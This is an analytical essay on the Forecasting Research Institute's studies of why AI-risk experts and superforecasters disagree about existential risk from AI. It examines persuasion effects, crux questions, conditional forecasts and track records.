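FRI had no control group of people with similar views who made both forecasts without arguing in between, so the effect of the arguments could be larger or smaller than it appears, or could even run the other way. For example, if the news alone would have brought the concerned group down to 15%, then the arguments kept their forecast higher, at 20%, and left the two sides further apart than they would have been without the discussion. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the 1979 experiment also lacked such a control group, and the objection applies just as much when the result is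 reassuring.

The tournament had no control group either, and Karger offers news about AI safety as one possible reason why the experts became less worried.

The choice of participants also limits the conclusions. Each side had only eleven people, and FRI chose them partly for being collaborative, which may have made polarization less likely. In the larger tournament, people selected themselves. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on those risks to spend dozens of hours on forecasts. Both absences would make the groups look closer together than they are.

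### An audience that moved in one evening

A much shorter exchange had a larger effect on people who were new to the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions afterward.

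About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

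The change depended on how familiar people already were with the arguments. Those who had heard only a little about them rose by 12 points on average, and none of the 15 went down. Those with moderate familiarity rose by 10 points, and those who had heard a great deal rose by 3. None of the ten self-described experts went up, and two went down.

Familiarity had no significant relationship to people's estimates before the event, but afterwards people with more familiarity tended to give lower ones. People with similar starting views heard the same discussion that evening and ended up further apart. This was not belief polarization, because the groups did not start on opposite sides. Almost all of the divergence came from newcomers, who moved in the same direction as everyone else but further. The experts' contribution to it is based on two people.

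Kestin and Soares also found that people's initial estimates did not significantly predict who shifted. If the talk had polarized the audience, people should have moved further in the direction they already leaned. But with 89 people and such wide ranges, the survey could easily have missed a weak pattern like this.

The study has no control group, but outside news is less of a problem over a single evening than over two months. Social pressure is a bigger problem, because people had just heard a speaker argue for a high number, and the speaker and the moderator ran the survey. People also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, when the discussion could have changed how much they thought they had known. The audience was unusual too. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5%.

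The Harvard result suggests that FRI's participants moved so little partly because most of them had heard the main arguments before. This explanation fits the 2023 groups well, since the skeptics had already spent months in the tournament. It fits the tournament itself less well, because some superforecasters there were probably hearing the arguments that AI could cause extinction for the first time, yet their median forecast went down.

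### How FRI accounts for the lack of movement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, their paper on the tournament, that neither side "materially moved the other's views" in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents weighing clues about a distant future. They argue that it is less puzzling if the participants had limited powers of reasoning and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where no result could embarrass them in their lifetimes.

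People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

Both findings have other explanations. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable can be expected to give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century. Outsiders may have misjudged superforecasters through unfamiliarity, because superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Hadshar notes that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' views, and that superforecasters were better only at predicting the views of other superforecasters.

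The lack of movement is also less puzzling from a Bayesian perspective than Karger and colleagues suggest. Seeing the same evidence doesn't necessarily close a gap in log-odds between two groups, and a few months of discussion may produce little new evidence about what will happen by 2100. The lack of movement is more puzzling if each side should have treated the other's considered opinion as evidence in itself.

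Rosenberg and colleagues are more tentative about why beliefs converged so little in the 2023 project. They ask how far people's beliefs depend on explicit arguments, and how far they depend on worldviews that are hard to put into words or on factors unrelated to evidence. As an example of such factors, they cite research on motivated cognition, which is reasoning shaped by what a person wants to be true. They do not report a test of this possibility.

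A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued that the two sides have unequal motives, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. If so, the concerned group should have been harder to move, but its median moved by five points while the skeptics' barely changed. This is weaker evidence against the commenter's argument than it seems, since three of the six who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, which a person can accept without conceding anything to the skeptics.

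## Why the gap stayed: testing the explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap in the 2023 project. The two sides might not have understood each other. They might have expected different things from AI by 2030, or they might have expected different things over the following centuries. Or they might have disagreed about something more basic than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

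### Whether the two sides understood each other

The blogger Scott Alexander had objected that many people in the 2022 tournament had probably never come across the arguments that AI could cause extinction. He thought even a smart person could not absorb them in a couple of months of discussion while also attending to a dozen other questions. If so, a more intensive exchange should have narrowed the gap between the groups.

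The 2023 project was more intensive, but the groups barely converged. At the end, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Both said the skeptics' case was that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They said the concerned group's case was that AI is progressing fast, that developers have incentives to be incautious, and that nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

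A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's case leaves out one of the group's arguments, that human survival would require many things to go right. The omission is important because that argument is the group's direct reply to the skeptics' favorite one.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because people can list an argument without appreciating its strength, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But Alexander's objection was about time and attention, and skeptics who spent a median of 80 hours on the project still put the risk near 0.1%.

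### What the next few years could settle

If two people disagree only about what will happen soon, and agree on what it would imply, waiting should resolve their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives extinction a 1% chance, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They differ because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They will agree once they know, in 2030, whether the growth happened.

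FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes like this and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which resolve by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe that their answers implied if the event did not happen.

The study ranked the questions by two measures. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast, so a dramatic event counts for little if the person thinks it very unlikely. Value of discrimination is how much the answer should shrink or widen the gap between two people's forecasts, averaged over the possible answers. A question that should shrink the gap is a convergent crux, and one that should widen it is a divergent crux. Both measures use logarithms, because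 a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a move from 15% to 18%.

The best convergent crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. FRI calculated its effect for all 121 pairings of a concerned participant with a skeptic. The median pair was Yael, who was concerned, and Blake, a skeptic (both aliases).

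| Chance of existential catastrophe | Yael | Blake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 19.4% | 0.20% | 19.2 |

Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Blake thought there was a 15% chance. FRI combined these into about 22%. Averaged over both outcomes, the gap shrinks by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%. It shrinks only if the evaluators find nothing, because Yael then becomes less worried. If they do find these abilities, both become more worried, but Yael's worry increases much more, so the gap widens.

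These effects are small partly for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%, so skeptics were bound to expect small changes in their forecasts. FRI therefore also compared each question with an infallible oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. The median concerned participant's best question was about 5% as valuable as the oracle, and the median skeptic's was about 10% as valuable. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that short-term expectations explain little of the gap. That is fair for single events, but they did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, and there may well be several by 2030.

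### The distant future, and how to reason about it

Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Skeptics expected that some important tasks would still need humans and that robotics would lag, and they thought people might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

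FRI also asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in human well-being.

| Chance of severe harm from AI | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. Widening the definition of harm closes much of the gap between the groups. The concerned group's final median was more than 150 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but about five times for severe harm by the same date. Extending the horizon to a thousand years removes most of the remaining gap.

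This suggests that the groups disagree about timing, though they may have had different harms in mind. Their median forecasts for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%. Also, nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 3023.

The different dates reflect different habits of reasoning. Many skeptics assumed that several things must all go wrong for humanity to go extinct. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. Many concerned participants assumed instead that several things must all go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires five independent successes at the same odds, the probability of extinction is about 97%. One concerned participant, Teshi, called the first style "default-success" and the second "default-failure".

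The skeptics and the concerned group disagree partly over which precedent applies. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species extinct. Both groups were therefore using base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Rosenberg and colleagues draw a contrast that is a little too neat when they describe the skeptics as relying more on base rates and the concerned group as more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

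One crux does support FRI's description. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 alignment would have a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed should work. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.1%.

Even so, FRI inferred these worldviews from the same debate it used them to explain. One commenter on its summary pointed out that the concerned group's trust in long arguments might be special pleading unless they reason the same way about other subjects. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen. A third agreed but didn't think this justified trusting long arguments about the future, since they are usually wrong. Nobody has yet run a similar project on another topic to see whether the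 same people divide the same way.

### Events that would push people apart

Like the imaginary forecasters, real participants drew opposite conclusions from fast growth. FRI asked what participants would think if, in some year before 2070, world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak. Ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight would lower it and four would not change it. Some thought such growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others thought it would signal danger to come.

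But this split appears within both groups. In the concerned group, five people would raise their estimate and six would lower it. Among the skeptics, five would raise it, two would lower it and four would not move. Belief polarization would require a concerned person to become more worried and a skeptic less worried, which would happen in only 10 of the 121 possible pairs. In 30 pairs, the two would move towards each other. FRI nonetheless ranks growth among the strongest divergent cruxes, because value of discrimination also depends on how far each person would move and how likely each thinks the event is.

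The most divergent crux was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, among them Nate Soares, would say by 2030 that their estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe had halved. If they did, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change.

The median pair on this question was Riley, a concerned participant who gave a 30% chance of catastrophe, and Claire, a skeptic who gave 0.0000001%. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, and would drop to 15% if they did. To be consistent, Riley's estimate would have to rise to about 33.8% if the researchers did not halve theirs. Claire gave the halving a 1% chance and would keep the same estimate either way.

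By Riley's own probabilities, this question should not widen the gap on average. Riley has a 20% chance of moving to 15% and an 80% chance of moving to 33.8%, which average out to the 30% where Riley started. The expected gap widens only when FRI combines Riley's 20% with Claire's 1%, which gives about 5%. The chance that Riley becomes more worried then rises from 80% to about 95%, and the expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

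The METR crux has the opposite effect for the same reason, which is that the skeptic expects less to happen. Blake thought the alarming discovery was less likely than Yael did, so combining their views gives more weight to evaluators finding nothing. If nothing happens, Yael is reassured that AI has not become dangerous, whereas Riley is disappointed that alignment has not become easier.

Neither pair would polarize, because Yael and Blake would move in the same direction and Claire would not move at all. A divergent crux can therefore widen a disagreement without anyone moving further towards their own side.

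### Whose change of mind would count

Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was about whether its own peers would change their minds. For the concerned group, this was again the question about alignment researchers. For the skeptics, it was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic's own estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

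One explanation is that people deferred to their group, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence. If people whose reasoning you trust become alarmed, they have probably seen something alarming. A skeptic with the alias Gus said of the alignment researchers, "It would in reality depend on why they are changing their mind", which someone who was simply deferring would not need to know.

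Trust of this kind can sustain disagreement without bias, since Henderson and Gebharter showed that different levels of trust in a source are enough to polarize two people. It would be biased assimilation if participants rated the same reasoning as weaker when it came from the other side. FRI did not test this, which would have required showing participants identical arguments attributed to different people.

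Some of the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Both questions were about people moving away from their own side's view. When an ally does that, it is surprising evidence against your position, but an opponent who does it is only moving closer to what you already believe. A skeptic at 0.1% has little reason to move just because a worried researcher goes from 30% to 15%. To separate trust from surprise, FRI would also have needed to ask what participants would think if alignment researchers became more worried, or superforecasters less.

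### How reliable these forecasts are

All of these results depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is little evidence on whether people can do this, and some of their own findings are discouraging. They asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe given such disasters was 37%, which was above their starting estimate. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, which was below their starting estimate.

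The project also provided a small test of whether participants changed their estimates as they said they would. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would change their estimates little, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public had started paying attention. People may also picture different events when they answer the same question. Someone who fears AI may imagine a system that resists a powerful government's attempts to shut it down, while a skeptic may imagine one that only technically meets the definition.

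Conditional forecasts are also hard for AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. The individual percentages in FRI's crux rankings therefore deserve little weight. The finding that the two groups care about different questions is more reliable, because their top cruxes did not overlap apart from each group's interest in its own peers.

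### What real events have done since

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to this result and to the scores AI achieved on three standard tests.

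| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, and this pattern has continued. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred.

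The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other technologies. Both groups overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would be by 2024 and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were further off on both. Experts seem to have expected faster change in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the existing trend, which somewhat supports the skeptics' habit of starting from the past.

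Participants' short-run accuracy didn't predict their long-run risk forecasts either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations were all close to zero, so someone deciding between the two sides can't simply follow whoever has been more accurate so far.

One of the 2023 cruxes was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Any of these would be a much harder mathematical feat than Olympiad gold. A panel would judge whether the key steps came from AI. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

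The 2023 skeptics expected more of AI than the concerned group did on one crux, giving it a 20% chance of solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics, compared with the concerned group's 10%. But neither group thought the outcome would matter much. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe would be 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't. The skeptics' median would be 0.12% if AI solved it and 0.10% if it didn't. The estimates assuming a solution were the same as the groups' medians at the end of the project, so by their own account, a solution would leave the gap about as it was.

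Experts' and superforecasters' expectations about AI progress, meanwhile, have converged. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now regularly surveys both groups and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which reported the panel's first results, found that experts and superforecasters differed little, and where they did, experts expected more progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that superforecasters had caught up by spring 2026. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact on society by 2040, experts had moved from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If so, the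 median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

They also largely agree about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk of a catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt. In 2023, by contrast, participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would be good or bad news, perhaps because growth, unlike fast progress alone, is a sign that people have kept AI under control.

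If the gap over catastrophe had come mainly from different expectations about progress, it should now be closing. The published summary of the 2026 survey doesn't show whether it is, because it gives medians for catastrophe only for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that they put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts had said 0.35% and 5%. The lower figure for 2050 doesn't show that experts became less worried, since the new panel also includes economists and policy researchers, and many of its members may never have been as worried as the specialists of 2022.
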